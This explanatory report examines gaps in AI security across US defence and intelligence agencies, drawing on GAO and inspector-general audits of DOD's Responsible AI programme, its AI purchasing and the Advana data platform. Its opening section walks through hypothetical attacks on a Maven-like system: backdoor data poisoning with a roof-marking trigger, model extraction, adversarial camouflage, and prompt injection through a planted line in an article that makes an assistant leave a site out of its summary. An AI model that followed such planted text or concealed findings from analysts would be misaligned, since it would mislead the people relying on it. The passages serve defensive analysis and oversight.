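# Gaps in Coordination and Practice in Securing AI Across National Security Agencies

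## What AI security means and who reviews it

AI security means protecting an AI system, including its data, its model and the machines it runs on, from attack, theft, tampering and misuse. Defence and intelligence agencies now have many AI systems to protect. The US Department of Defense (DOD) had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Auditors, inspectors general, legislators and outside researchers have asked how well agencies protect these systems. Most of their published work concerns the United States.

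One of the better-known uses is Maven, which DOD started in 2017. Its software detects and labels objects in images and video, which helps military commands locate things and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Suppose an adversary wants a missile launcher to escape the notice of a system like this. There are at least six places to try. (The attacks here are a worked example, not a record of anything that happened to Maven.)

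### Six ways into an image-recognition system

**Training data.** The system's model learned from a large stock of labelled pictures. Data poisoning means corrupting that stock so that the model later misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard catalogue of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts poisoning partly by what the attacker wants. Some poisoning makes the model worse across the board, and some makes it wrong about a few chosen pictures. To create a backdoor, the attacker adds training pictures in which vehicles with a certain shape painted on the roof are labelled "lorry". The model learns the association and performs normally in testing, but later labels a launcher with that shape on its roof as a lorry. Ordinary cybersecurity rules protect the picture store against intruders, but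 they do much less about pictures that were already corrupt when the agency collected them from a public source or received them from a contractor.

**Model weights.** Training produces a set of numbers, the model weights, and whoever copies them has the model. A thief can copy the file from a server, and the usual rules on access, encryption and logging apply. An attacker can also steal a model without breaking in, by sending it many queries and working out details of its design or weights from the answers, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction. With a good copy from either method, an adversary's engineers can test disguises for the launcher at home until one works. They may also be able to infer whether a particular picture was in the training data, which could reveal what an intelligence agency's cameras had seen.

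Organisations increasingly build on models and code from outside suppliers. A supplier, or an attacker who has compromised one, can plant malicious code in them. Rules on software supply chains address part of this risk, for instance by requiring an inventory of components. They help less when the tampering is in a model's weights, because a reviewer cannot read several billion numbers the way they would read a program line by line.

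**Inputs.** The adversary can change the scene being imaged without tampering with the computers. A slightly altered image that causes a model to misclassify it is an adversarial example, and using one against a working system is an evasion attack. Researchers have used altered images to make vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and misidentify people wearing glasses. A pattern on the launcher's camouflage net might have a similar effect. Cybersecurity rules hardly apply to these attacks because they don't involve breaking into a system.

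Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. A model that only classifies pixels takes no instructions, so prompt injection does not apply to it. The risk arises when someone attaches a language model, such as an assistant that searches connected databases for reports about the place in the picture and drafts a summary for the analyst. The application joins the designer's trusted instructions and the untrusted text into a single input, so one line planted in a foreign news article might be enough to make the assistant leave a certain site out of its summary. Ordinary access rules can reduce the damage by limiting which files the assistant can open, but they do not stop the model from following the planted line.

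**User accounts.** Ordinary security rules cover stolen passwords, but a stolen password matters more than it used to. An attacker with an account on an AI system can send it queries, which is all that model extraction and many evasion attacks require. Basic security measures do not address those attacks.

Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar boundary. They leave attacks on the platform that hosts a model to traditional cybersecurity and catalogue only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. Most of the computers used in military and intelligence work are "national security systems", which follow cybersecurity rules separate from those for civilian agencies.

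The two sides also differ in how much anyone can prove. Some modern encryption comes with a mathematical proof that it is secure under stated conditions, but no such proof exists for the widely used machine-learning methods. Vassilev and colleagues say that people adopt many of the defences because they appear to work. An auditor can establish that an agency enforces its password policy, but establishing that a model contains no backdoor is harder. The catalogue is also still growing. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on attacks against AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as give answers. Comments are open until 18 December.

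### What AI security is not

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks by which an organisation decides how AI is built, bought and used. It covers who may approve a new version of Maven, what testing that version needs first and who trains the analysts. Security depends partly on governance, since somebody has to be responsible for protecting the model. But an agency with well-run committees can still have a poisoned model, and nobody may have clear authority to switch off a model that is well protected.

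Many public reviews of AI examine governance and discuss security only briefly. GAO's October 2026 report, for example, covers "Responsible AI", DOD's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO did not set out to test whether an adversary could get into any of those systems.

Accidents also need to be separated from attacks. If Maven mislabels a truck because of fog, that is a failure of accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no adversary from their scope. By contrast, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, groups attacks on AI systems with harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This grouping is reasonable for people who have to respond to an incident whatever its cause, but a count of incidents based on it would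 reveal little about security.

The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft of guidelines for organisations, separates securing AI systems from using AI in cyber defence and from thwarting AI-enabled attacks. NIST draws the three as overlapping circles, and they do overlap. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a convincing fake email to a Maven analyst is threatening an AI system with AI. But the defence is the same as for any fake email, and payroll staff need it just as much.

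### Coordination gaps and practice gaps

Reviewers find two broad kinds of failure. One is a coordination gap between organisations, which includes unclear roles, duplicated work, and lessons that one office learns and never passes on. DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) sets policy on Responsible AI, the military services and defence agencies carry it out, and a shared forum exists to resolve problems. GAO recommended that the CDAO define the forum's roles and responsibilities and how often it meets.

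A practice gap is one organisation's failure to do what good security or its own rules require. A plausible example comes from the same audit, in which GAO also told the CDAO to address its workforce needs for Responsible AI. Otherwise, DOD may miss objectives it set for itself. Both examples concern governance. The equivalent practice gap in security would be an office's failure to log every access to its model weights when it is required to do so.

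### Who the reviewers are

**GAO** belongs to the legislative branch and works mostly on instructions from Congress. The October 2026 audit, for example, began with a provision in a Senate committee's report on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law. GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records and can go to court for them, but not when the records relate to activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In practice, it can see much more of what DOD does than of what the spy agencies do. It reports to Congress and publishes most of its work, withholding classified or sensitive versions, but it cannot force agencies to act. When GAO wanted DOD to act on its earlier AI recommendations, the most it could do was suggest that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

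**Inspectors general** are independent auditors and investigators inside agencies who report to both the agency's head and Congress. They can normally see their own agency's records, including classified ones, and can subpoena documents from contractors, but they cannot order the agency to fix what they find. The Secretary of Defense can also stop an audit that touches on intelligence or operational plans, on national security grounds, though Congress must then be told. The heads of some intelligence agencies have a similar power.

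**Congressional committees** are the only American reviewers here with real power to compel. They can subpoena witnesses and documents, and Congress can put requirements into law or withhold money. By law, the executive branch must keep the intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities. But committees rarely examine technical systems themselves. They rely on agency briefings, and on GAO and the inspectors general to check what the briefings leave out.

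**Allied review bodies** vary in their access to classified material. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has unusually wide access. By law it may see everything the departments hold, including classified and legally privileged material, except Cabinet confidences. In *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, its chair, Deschamps (2025), notified the prime minister and twelve other ministers that NSIRA was starting a government-wide review, which might include independent inspections of some technical systems. As its title indicates, the review is about use and governance. NSIRA's recommendations do not bind ministers. In the United Kingdom, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see classified material, but ministers may withhold some of it and the prime minister can require cuts to the committee's reports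 before publication.

**Research institutes** have no right to see agency information and cannot compel anyone to provide it. They work from public documents, interviews, or whatever an agency chooses to show them under contract. An agency that contracts with them may also have a say in what they publish. They write for the public and their funders. Their one advantage is that they can obtain a commercial or freely downloadable model and attack it themselves. This can produce direct evidence of a weakness in that model, but not in the version an agency runs on a closed network.

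Together, these limits bias the public record. Reviewers with deep access to intelligence systems can publish only part of what they learn, and agencies have good reason to classify detailed accounts of unfixed weaknesses. A lack of published security findings about an agency is therefore poor evidence that its systems are secure.

### How an audit finding is built

Under GAO's auditing standards, U.S. government auditors build a finding from up to four parts: the criteria (the rule or good practice that should apply), the condition (what the auditors observed), the cause and the effect. Which parts a finding needs depends on the audit's objectives. Auditors normally follow the finding with a recommendation aimed at the cause.

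In a hypothetical case, an agency's policy requires a named official to approve every change to a model's weights. Auditors sample 40 changes and find no approval for 12. They learn that the programme office and the contractor each believed the other was keeping the record. As a result, a tampered model could have gone into service unnoticed. The auditors recommend that the agency assign the record-keeping to one of them in writing.

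The effect in this example is harm that could have happened. The auditors did not find a tampered model, and many published findings likewise describe exposure to harm rather than actual harm. The missing approvals resulted from a failure of coordination between two organisations, although they look like a practice gap. If a single office had known its duty and skipped it, the condition would be the same but the remedy would be quite different.

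The choice of criteria also affects what auditors can find. Auditors can easily hold an agency to its own policy or to a binding rule. But NIST's catalogue of attacks is voluntary guidance, and Vassilev and colleagues state that it sets no legal standard, so an agency criticised for ignoring it can answer that it never had to follow it. This is probably one reason why so many findings about AI concern roles, plans and inventories, which have written requirements, and so few concern poisoning or evasion.

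A published recommendation stays "open" until the auditor accepts that the agency has carried it out. An open recommendation may therefore be one the agency rejected, has partly carried out, or believes it has finished.

### "Department of War" and "Super Intelligence"

Recent documents use two names for the Department of Defense (DOD). On 5 September 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), published in the Federal Register, which allows DOD to use "Department of War" as a secondary title in correspondence, public communications and other non-statutory documents. References in law to the Department of Defense remain controlling. The House voted in July 2026 to make the change statutory (AP, *House votes for Department of War renaming as part of an annual defense bill*, 2026), but negotiators dropped the provision from the compromise bill that they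 released on 8 December (Williams, *Congress Rejects Trump's Department of War Rebrand*, 2026). The department's legal name has therefore not changed, and the "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War" of January 2026 is a DOD strategy.

The other change came on 29 September 2026, when the White House issued *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the new terms cover exactly the technologies that already met the legal definition of AI, although in the technology industry superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The legal definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations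 or decisions for goals people have set, so an "SI incident" in a NIST document may involve only a spam filter.

The order applies to the executive branch and does not change statutes, so GAO, which works for Congress, could publish a report called *Artificial Intelligence* two weeks later. Executive agencies have not been consistent either, and Giella found both terms on the same government web pages. Anyone looking for federal documents from late 2026 onwards needs to search for both terms.

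## What the Government Accountability Office's audits found

GAO has audited DOD's handling of AI several times since 2022. The published audits mainly cover how the department plans for, staffs, buys and oversees AI, so most of their findings concern governance. Some findings also concern AI security, usually because a missing rule or an unfilled post leaves nobody in a position to notice an attack.

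### Responsible AI in DOD, October 2026

The most recent of these audits is the October 2026 report on Responsible AI. A Senate provision called for GAO to review how DOD was carrying out and overseeing its guidance on the subject. Largely because of this request, the auditors compared the department with its own guidance.

DOD had built up this guidance in stages. It adopted a set of AI ethical principles in February 2020. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense issued a memorandum with six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice. A 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, then turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort, which are tasks for particular DOD offices, such as developing a tool or a process for some stage of an AI system's life. One of the first tasks to be finished was for each component to name or hire someone to lead its Responsible AI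 work. ("Component" is DOD's word for a military service, agency or command.)

As of April 2026, nearly four years after DOD published its plan, the CDAO's records still listed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort as incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit. The count is hard to interpret on its own because naming a lead and building a testing process each count as one line.

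The auditors worked from September 2024 to October 2026. They read DOD's guidance, interviewed officials and surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven. Each component answered questions about one use of AI. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how widespread any problem is. They are a small share of the 378 uses that DOD had reported, and CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher.

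Nearly every component had some oversight on paper. Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. EconoTimes reported less reassuring answers about individual systems. Four respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. Requirements formally state what a system has to do, so they shape both what the contractor builds and what the testers check. Four respondents said their offices had not identified operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven said someone would.

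NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described the result as AI projects not always following the department's own guidelines closely. Ten self-reported cases can support that description, but not an estimate of how often projects depart from the guidelines.

The answers about monitoring have some bearing on security. The first sign of a backdoor may be an odd result in use, and an office that does not watch outputs has little chance of seeing it. An office that does monitor can still miss one. If a Maven operator tracks only average accuracy, one launcher mislabelled as a lorry among thousands of correct labels will hardly change the figure. A yes to the question about operational risks is also limited evidence of security, because an office could truthfully give that answer after considering only bad weather and user error.

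Two written responses came closer to addressing security. The Air Force said that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The audit of Responsible AI raised this as an accountability problem, but it is also a security problem, because an office that does not know what data a model was trained on cannot check that data for poisoning. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Those are mostly governance tools, but without them, staff working on some of the most sensitive systems have less help in assessing those systems.

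The rest of the audit concerns governance, and its main finding is a coordination gap. The Responsible AI Working Council, the forum shared by the CDAO and the components, has existed since May 2021, but CDAO officials acknowledged that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

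Bot Mutiny recounts that while the council had lapsed, officials from four components had problems that they told GAO collaboration would have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan. Air Force officials, who were building their own governance structure, struggled to obtain other components' practices. The council has met again since, but it has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. In effect, GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter.

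GAO's other recommendation, on the workforce, responds to a shortage of staff. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for the CDAO's Responsible AI work, including an AI ethicist. The office had filled three by February 2026, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office restructured. It had moved under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering in August 2025. DOD nonetheless agreed, by email, with both recommendations.

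The vacancies matter somewhat for security, because CDAO officials described the division's job as building trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing, evaluation and monitoring. But it is unclear whether seven more people would have spent any time on attacks, since ethicists and red teams have different skills.

### Buying AI, April 2026

Defence agencies buy much of their AI, or its main parts, from companies, and the contract often determines what an agency can inspect, test and change. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis requested the review that GAO published in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*.

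The auditors studied 13 purchases in depth at four agencies: DOD, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's central purchasing. They analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials who ran the programmes. They used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to help pick the four DOD purchases: Maven; NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot; Cyclops, which helps crews of the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle find targets; and Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure and testing services. As in the October audit, the sample does not support claims about all purchases.

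In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, told agencies to share what they learn from buying AI, including useful contract clauses, through an online repository that the General Services Administration (GSA) develops. GAO found that the four agencies were not ready to do so because they were not systematically collecting lessons. Officials at all four said they were not doing this because their policies did not require it. The auditors read the policies and confirmed this. Some of the policies described learning lessons as valuable, but none, including GSA's, contained a formal requirement or process for recording them.

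GAO's evidence on the agencies' policies dates from September 2025, before OMB's 29 December deadline for bringing those policies into line. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require collection, and DHS planned to change its procurement guide by July 2026.

DOD has less excuse than the other agencies because its 2022 Responsible AI plan had already called for something similar. Under the plan, the CDAO was to work with other offices on an acquisition toolkit containing standard contract language on testing, performance monitoring and data rights. More than three years later, DOD was still developing the toolkit.

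Officials at the agencies told GAO that they each had to work out how to buy AI on their own. The agencies' failure to record what they learned is a gap in practice, and it creates a gap in coordination because they cannot share lessons they have not recorded.

### Which lost lessons bear on security

The most direct security lesson comes from a civilian programme, VA's Automated Decision Support, which helps staff assess veterans' benefits claims. Its officials told GAO that VA's standard contract language for AI was out of date and that the standard security terms were not enough to protect veterans' information. They were writing fuller terms, and also wanted standard government-wide wording to help hold suppliers accountable for information security risks. A DOD contracting officer facing the same problem could use VA's new clauses, but without a working repository would learn of them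 only by chance.

DOD first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. NGA officials later found that they could not hold contractors to their weekly deliverables because the contracts did not define them clearly enough. The officials have been adding measures of model performance before awarding follow-on contracts. They have also given small contracts to several companies to test their products before making a larger commitment.

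The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, wanted a generative AI tool to help local communities write plans for natural disasters. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract instead of negotiating a new one, and the terms of that contract did not let it require the supplier to test the tool after the award. GAO reported this as an obstacle to improving the tool, and it would also be an obstacle to securing one. Suppliers update their models often, so the version an agency is running may not be the version it tested. An agency that can require tests only before purchase therefore has little means of detecting later tampering.

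Under OMB's guidance, an agency running an independent evaluation should use test data that the supplier cannot see and that resembles real-world data as closely as possible. This makes it harder for a company to tune its model to the test. It would help less against a backdoor, because the test data would contain the attacker's trigger only by chance. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist, even for ordinary performance.

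**Data rights** are the permissions a contract gives the government to use, copy or share data and software. Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed found them difficult. NGA's Maven staff held a two-day meeting of lawyers, contracting officers and programme managers about data rights and still wanted more training afterwards. They were concerned about future competition, because an agency without the right permissions may have to keep buying from the same company.

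The same permissions also affect security, although GAO does not make this connection. An agency with no right to examine training data cannot check it for poisoned images. If the agency discovers that someone has corrupted its model, it may be unable to give clean data to another contractor to rebuild it. Suppliers' rights to agency data matter too. GSA's contract terms for USAi, a platform that offers federal agencies several companies' chatbots, limit the suppliers' access to users' conversations. A defence office without such a clause could end up with its analysts' questions stored on a company's servers, and the questions alone might reveal what the office is interested in.

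In another FEMA case, the agency used a model to assess building damage from aerial images, and staff noticed that it had trouble telling some types of dwelling apart. They also expected errors in regions that looked different from the training images. They told the supplier about the dwellings but did not document the problem, and FEMA later extended its use of the supplier for another year. It has since retired the system. This was a failure of accuracy with no adversary involved, but someone planning an evasion attack would want a list of the things a model tends to confuse. The people defending a military version of such a model ought to have that list before an attacker does.

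Agencies sometimes acquire AI without asking for it. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier included a chatbot that GSA's requirements had not mentioned. GAO noted that purchases led by the supplier can be quick but may lack terms specific to AI, which raises the risk of unexpected costs and declining reliability. There is also a security risk, because if nobody planned for a chatbot, quite possibly nobody considered prompt injection before connecting it to the agency's records.

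DOD often buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall mostly outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it used them for deals with four leading AI companies, with ceilings of $200 million. These agreements can be more flexible than ordinary contracts, and they appeal to companies that rarely work for the government. But they do not always contain an ordinary contract's default clauses, so officials have to decide which protections to include. A library of clauses that had worked elsewhere would be most useful for these agreements.

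The last security-related problem is a shortage of expertise. Officials at every agency said they lacked ready access to technical specialists. A DHS programme that uses machine learning to detect cyber threats was short of both data scientists and cybersecurity experts. The shortage also limits the benefit of fixing the other problems, since even an agency with excellent contractual rights to inspect a model needs someone who knows how to do it.

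Much of the audit does not deal specifically with security. It covers serious problems of cost and speed, but solving them would not make a model better protected. The Army, for example, rejected a proposal for the XM-30 that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year in AI licence fees, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. VA officials complained that an ordinary contract can take two years to award.

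### Weaknesses that recur

Some of the 2026 findings resemble those of three older audits. In March 2022, GAO reviewed nine DOD strategies and plans related to AI and found that none fully described the necessary resources or the risks of adopting the technology. DOD's inventory of its AI activities left out the classified ones, and the department had no overall plan for completing it. DOD also had not finished its guidance on which parts of the department were responsible for what when they worked together on AI.

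In June 2023, GAO found that many parts of DOD were already buying, developing or using AI without department-wide guidance on how to acquire it. The auditors had asked 13 private companies how they bought AI successfully so that DOD could draw on their answers.

The third audit, in December 2023, examined DOD's AI workforce. DOD normally counts a specialised workforce by defining its jobs and then coding them in personnel databases. GAO found that DOD had defined the AI jobs but had not assigned responsibility or set a timetable for the remaining steps, including the coding. The department therefore could not say how many AI specialists it had or how many it would need. DOD agreed only in part with the three recommendations. The news site DefenseScoop reported that the department disputed some of the findings and proposed new wording for the recommendations.

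Two of these weaknesses clearly persist. GAO found undefined roles in AI collaboration across DOD in 2022 and in the Responsible AI council in 2026. It also found staffing problems in both 2023, when DOD could not count its AI workforce, and 2026, when one office had filled only three of its ten posts. The unfinished toolkit and uncollected lessons in the April 2026 audit also look much like the lack of purchasing guidance in 2023. The inventory has improved in that CDAO officials can now give a figure, though they believe it is too low.

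DOD has also carried out six of the seven recommendations in the 2022 audit, according to GAO. It published a new AI strategy and a common vocabulary in 2023, then set up a process for reviewing the strategy each year. The remaining recommendation is about roles and responsibilities, and DOD now expects to complete it in April 2027. It has probably taken longer because many offices must agree on who has authority over whom, whereas a single office can write a strategy or a glossary. Reorganisation makes this harder. When DOD moved the CDAO in 2025, it had to revise the office's charter, which was less than a year old.

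All three older audits are about governance, but two of their findings also matter for security. An organisation cannot protect a system it does not know it has, so an incomplete inventory can leave systems undefended. A department that cannot count its AI specialists presumably also does not know how many of them can attack a model or detect an attack by someone else.

### The argument over federated implementation

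Many of these findings stem from how DOD chose to organise the work. CDAO officials told GAO that the department takes a "federated, collaborative approach" to Responsible AI. The CDAO sets policy and offers services such as training, while the components have to find the money, people and expertise for their own tasks. DOD's 2023 AI strategy gives components further latitude, as each is to follow it according to its own assessment of how mature it is, its mission and the laws that apply to it.

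The case for this arrangement is fairly strong. The ten uses in GAO's survey included automatic target recognition and AI agents, and no small central office could know enough to supervise everything from targeting aids to office chatbots. An intelligence agency also works under different laws from the Marine Corps. DOD sees Responsible AI partly as a way to adopt AI faster, because it expects people to use systems they trust. In its January 2026 strategy, DOD puts even more weight on speed and calls for an "AI first" fighting force. Sending every decision through a central office would slow adoption. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, made a related argument, saying that the CDAO's move within the department had allowed the office to work much more quickly.

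GAO's survey offers DOD some support, because components evidently did not need a central forum to start governing their AI systems. GAO conducted most of the survey in the summer of 2025, while the council was not meeting, but all ten components had taken at least one step towards governing the AI system they described, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

GAO did not recommend that DOD give up the federated approach, and its criticism is narrower than some headlines suggest. Components that work separately need a way to share solutions and settle disputes, and DOD had let that lapse. The Air Force's difficulty in finding out what other components had done is the kind of problem one would expect, as is the variation in the survey answers. Three respondents could not say whether anyone would monitor their systems, which suggests that a component assessing its own maturity may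 not know what it is missing.

On the evidence GAO collected, its case is the stronger one, and DOD's acceptance of both recommendations leaves little formal disagreement. The two still differ over priorities. Writing a charter takes few resources, but filling the seven empty posts competes with everything else the January 2026 strategy demands. The content of Responsible AI is also changing. The new strategy says DOD should use models free of supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and it directs the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line. Components may reasonably hesitate to finish the tasks in a 2022 plan if they expect DOD to rewrite it.

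GAO did not examine how security affects coordination. Many components may use models from the same few companies, so a hidden flaw in one model could affect every component that uses it. Local teams probably know best which adversary would want to fool their system and how, but the component that finds a shared flaw first needs to know whom to tell. A council that meets regularly, with a charter specifying who attends, would be one way to pass on the warning, although DOD did not create this council for that purpose.

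### What these methods miss

GAO based these audits on policies, contracts, survey answers and interviews. These sources are good evidence of whether a council has a charter or an office has filled its posts, but much weaker evidence of whether a system would withstand an attack.

Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, but a survey records only what respondents believe or are willing to say. An auditor could test this claim by feeding the system altered images, with permission, and seeing whether anyone raised the alarm. Similarly, guidance that provides for an oversight body does not show that the body does any oversight. The Responsible AI council remained in guidance throughout the months when it did not meet.

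An office with no charter, few staff and untidy records may still have excellent engineers who attack their own model every week. GAO would be right to report these shortcomings, but a reader might wrongly conclude from them that the model was easy to fool.

GAO can test AI directly. In work released on 18 November 2026, its investigators covertly used common AI platforms and got them to create viable attack plans. The work examined whether the public could misuse commercial products and involved no defence systems.

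GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published the same month, assesses a technology and does not audit how well any defence or intelligence agency protects its own AI. It examines how attackers use AI and how defenders use it to protect information systems. GAO reviewed literature, interviewed specialists and held a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. The experts warned that generative AI brings new risks and gives attackers more places to target. They also noted that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence. The report offers policymakers 16 options, including checking the output of AI security tools before and during use.

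As of early December 2026, GAO does not appear to have published any audit devoted to AI security in those agencies. It may have done such work without releasing it publicly. For instance, GAO first issued its 2022 strategy audit as a sensitive report in February, then published a version in March that left out information DOD considered sensitive.

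## What inspectors general found inside defence and intelligence agencies

Inspectors general are better placed than GAO to find weaknesses in AI security because of their access to classified records, but most of what they have published about AI concerns governance. The clearest exception is a May 2026 audit of Advana, a DOD data platform, in which auditors tested controls one at a time and counted the failures. Eighteen months earlier, the same office had reported that the responsibilities of the CDAO, which owns Advana, had not been settled.

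### The CDAO's missing charter

That office is DOD's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG, or DoW OIG under its secondary title). For its earlier report, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024), the office planned to assess how well the CDAO was developing AI strategy and policy, and how well it was acquiring and developing AI products. Evaluators found so much policy unfinished that they covered only the first subject and said they would consider a later evaluation of the second. Security questions would most likely have come up in the assessment of AI products.

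The work ran from January 2023 to June 2024. Evaluators interviewed officials from the CDAO, the office of DOD's Chief Information Officer (CIO), the privacy and civil liberties office and the office that oversees the publication of DOD policy. They also read memorandums, drafts and correspondence, but did not test any AI system.

DOD formed the CDAO by merging four organisations, including the team behind Advana, and the new office started work in February 2022. The deputy secretary of defense ordered a charter for it by 1 June 2022. Two years after that deadline, the charter and the more detailed instruction meant to accompany it were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across DOD and a shortage of staff to publish policy. The plan for carrying out DOD's November 2023 AI strategy was also unfinished.

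In the meantime, more than 60 directives, memorandums and other authoritative documents still named one of the four merged organisations as their owner. The draft charter and instruction would have cancelled or absorbed six of them, leaving the rest assigned to offices that no longer existed.

The CDAO disputed part of this, saying it was already following implementation guidance for the strategy. It also asked the evaluators to attribute uneven use of AI across components to DOD's "siloed structure". The evaluators refused because they had collected no evidence for that explanation. They closed the recommendation on the plan once the CDAO gave them the final guidance, but left the one on the charter and instruction open. DOD has since issued the charter.

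The finding most relevant to security is a disagreement between the CDAO's and CIO's offices. Officials from both told evaluators that they disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" included, particularly for cloud systems that contain AI. The deputy secretary had made the CDAO responsible for creating this infrastructure to support AI, while the CIO was already responsible for policy on operating and protecting DOD's information technology.

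A disagreement like this could leave a security control without an owner. Suppose the CDAO provides a shared cloud service on which components train models, and somebody has to log every copy made of the model weights. The CIO's staff might reasonably see the log as part of the AI service and leave it to the CDAO. If the CDAO's staff, just as reasonably, saw it as protection of an IT system and left it to the CIO, nobody would keep the log.

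DoD OIG did not show that this had happened. The evaluators named no control that lacked an owner, and interviews about policy were unlikely to uncover one. Officials feared that two offices would claim the same task, and much of their concern seems to have been about money. In response, the CIO and CDAO had begun building a joint database of AI spending. They had also settled one boundary in March 2024, when the CIO handed the CDAO two existing policies on data sharing. The evaluation is therefore good evidence of a coordination gap in governance, but the gap's effect on security remains a guess.

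### Advana

In the NDAA for fiscal year 2018, Congress required DOD to build a data repository for analysing its business operations as a whole. By May 2025 the repository, called Advana (short for Advancing Analytics), held about 65.7 petabytes of data from at least 55 DOD components and federal organisations. Military and civilian officials use its analytical and AI tools to help make decisions. False data in the repository could mislead any AI tool that relies on it.

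DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined how data enters Advana, which draws on 437 source systems. The audit covered 387 of them and excluded 50 financial systems that accounting firms already audit every year.

An interface is a connection through which two systems exchange information, whether by cloud service, file transfer or email. Interface controls are automatic or manual checks meant to ensure that the data arrives accurate, complete and on time. If a depot's computer sends Advana a nightly file of missile stocks, for instance, one control is a written agreement about what the file contains and who protects it. Another rejects any record whose quantity is a word instead of a number, and a third warns the depot if the file fails to load.

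DOD requires these controls to follow a NIST catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal systems. The CIO's office had allowed Advana to keep using the older of two editions, which lacks eight newer controls that affect interfaces. The auditors chose 20 controls they considered critical from the older edition and rated 15 effective and five not effective.

The score is less reassuring than it looks, because ten of the 20 controls require only that an organisation establish policy and procedures on some subject, such as risk assessment. Advana passed all ten of those but failed five of the other ten: managing accounts, making agreements with connected systems, validating incoming data, handling errors, and handling and retaining information.

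The CDAO had no data sharing agreement for 78 of the 387 systems, or 20 percent. Its playbook required one, but staff did not check for one before connecting a system. The Global Decision Support System, which the auditors examined closely, had been feeding Advana since November 2021, but its owner and the CDAO did not sign an agreement until October 2024, during the audit. Without an agreement, a system's owner may not know which restrictions on access or use apply to the data.

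**Privileged access.** According to the CDAO, 29 people had accounts that let them change interface settings or affect how Advana processed incoming data. Each needed an approved form explaining why. The auditors found fault with 26 of the 29 forms:

- 23 lacked a signature from a supervisor, security manager or information owner.
- 14 were for contractors whose access, according to the form, had already expired, in one case in May 2019.
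- Five supported only ordinary access.
- One lacked the supervisor's confirmation that the person needed the data.

Some forms had several faults. The auditors did not check whether anyone had extended the 14 contractors' access by other means, so some contractors may have had a good reason to keep it. The auditors still warned that people who keep such access unnecessarily could manipulate data.

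**Ordinary accounts.** Advana disabled an account after 180 days without use, or when the user or a supervisor asked. Nobody periodically reviewed whether ordinary users still needed access. Someone who moved to another job could therefore keep an account indefinitely by logging in at least once every 180 days, especially if the new supervisor did not know about the account.

**Validation.** Advana did not routinely check the length, format or permitted values of data from the 387 systems. The CDAO left system owners and users to set up their own checks. Users of the three systems the auditors examined had done so, but the auditors could not say whether others had. The CDAO did run validation checks on financial data from 50 systems, which suggests that it could have done so more widely, although 387 systems would be harder to cover.

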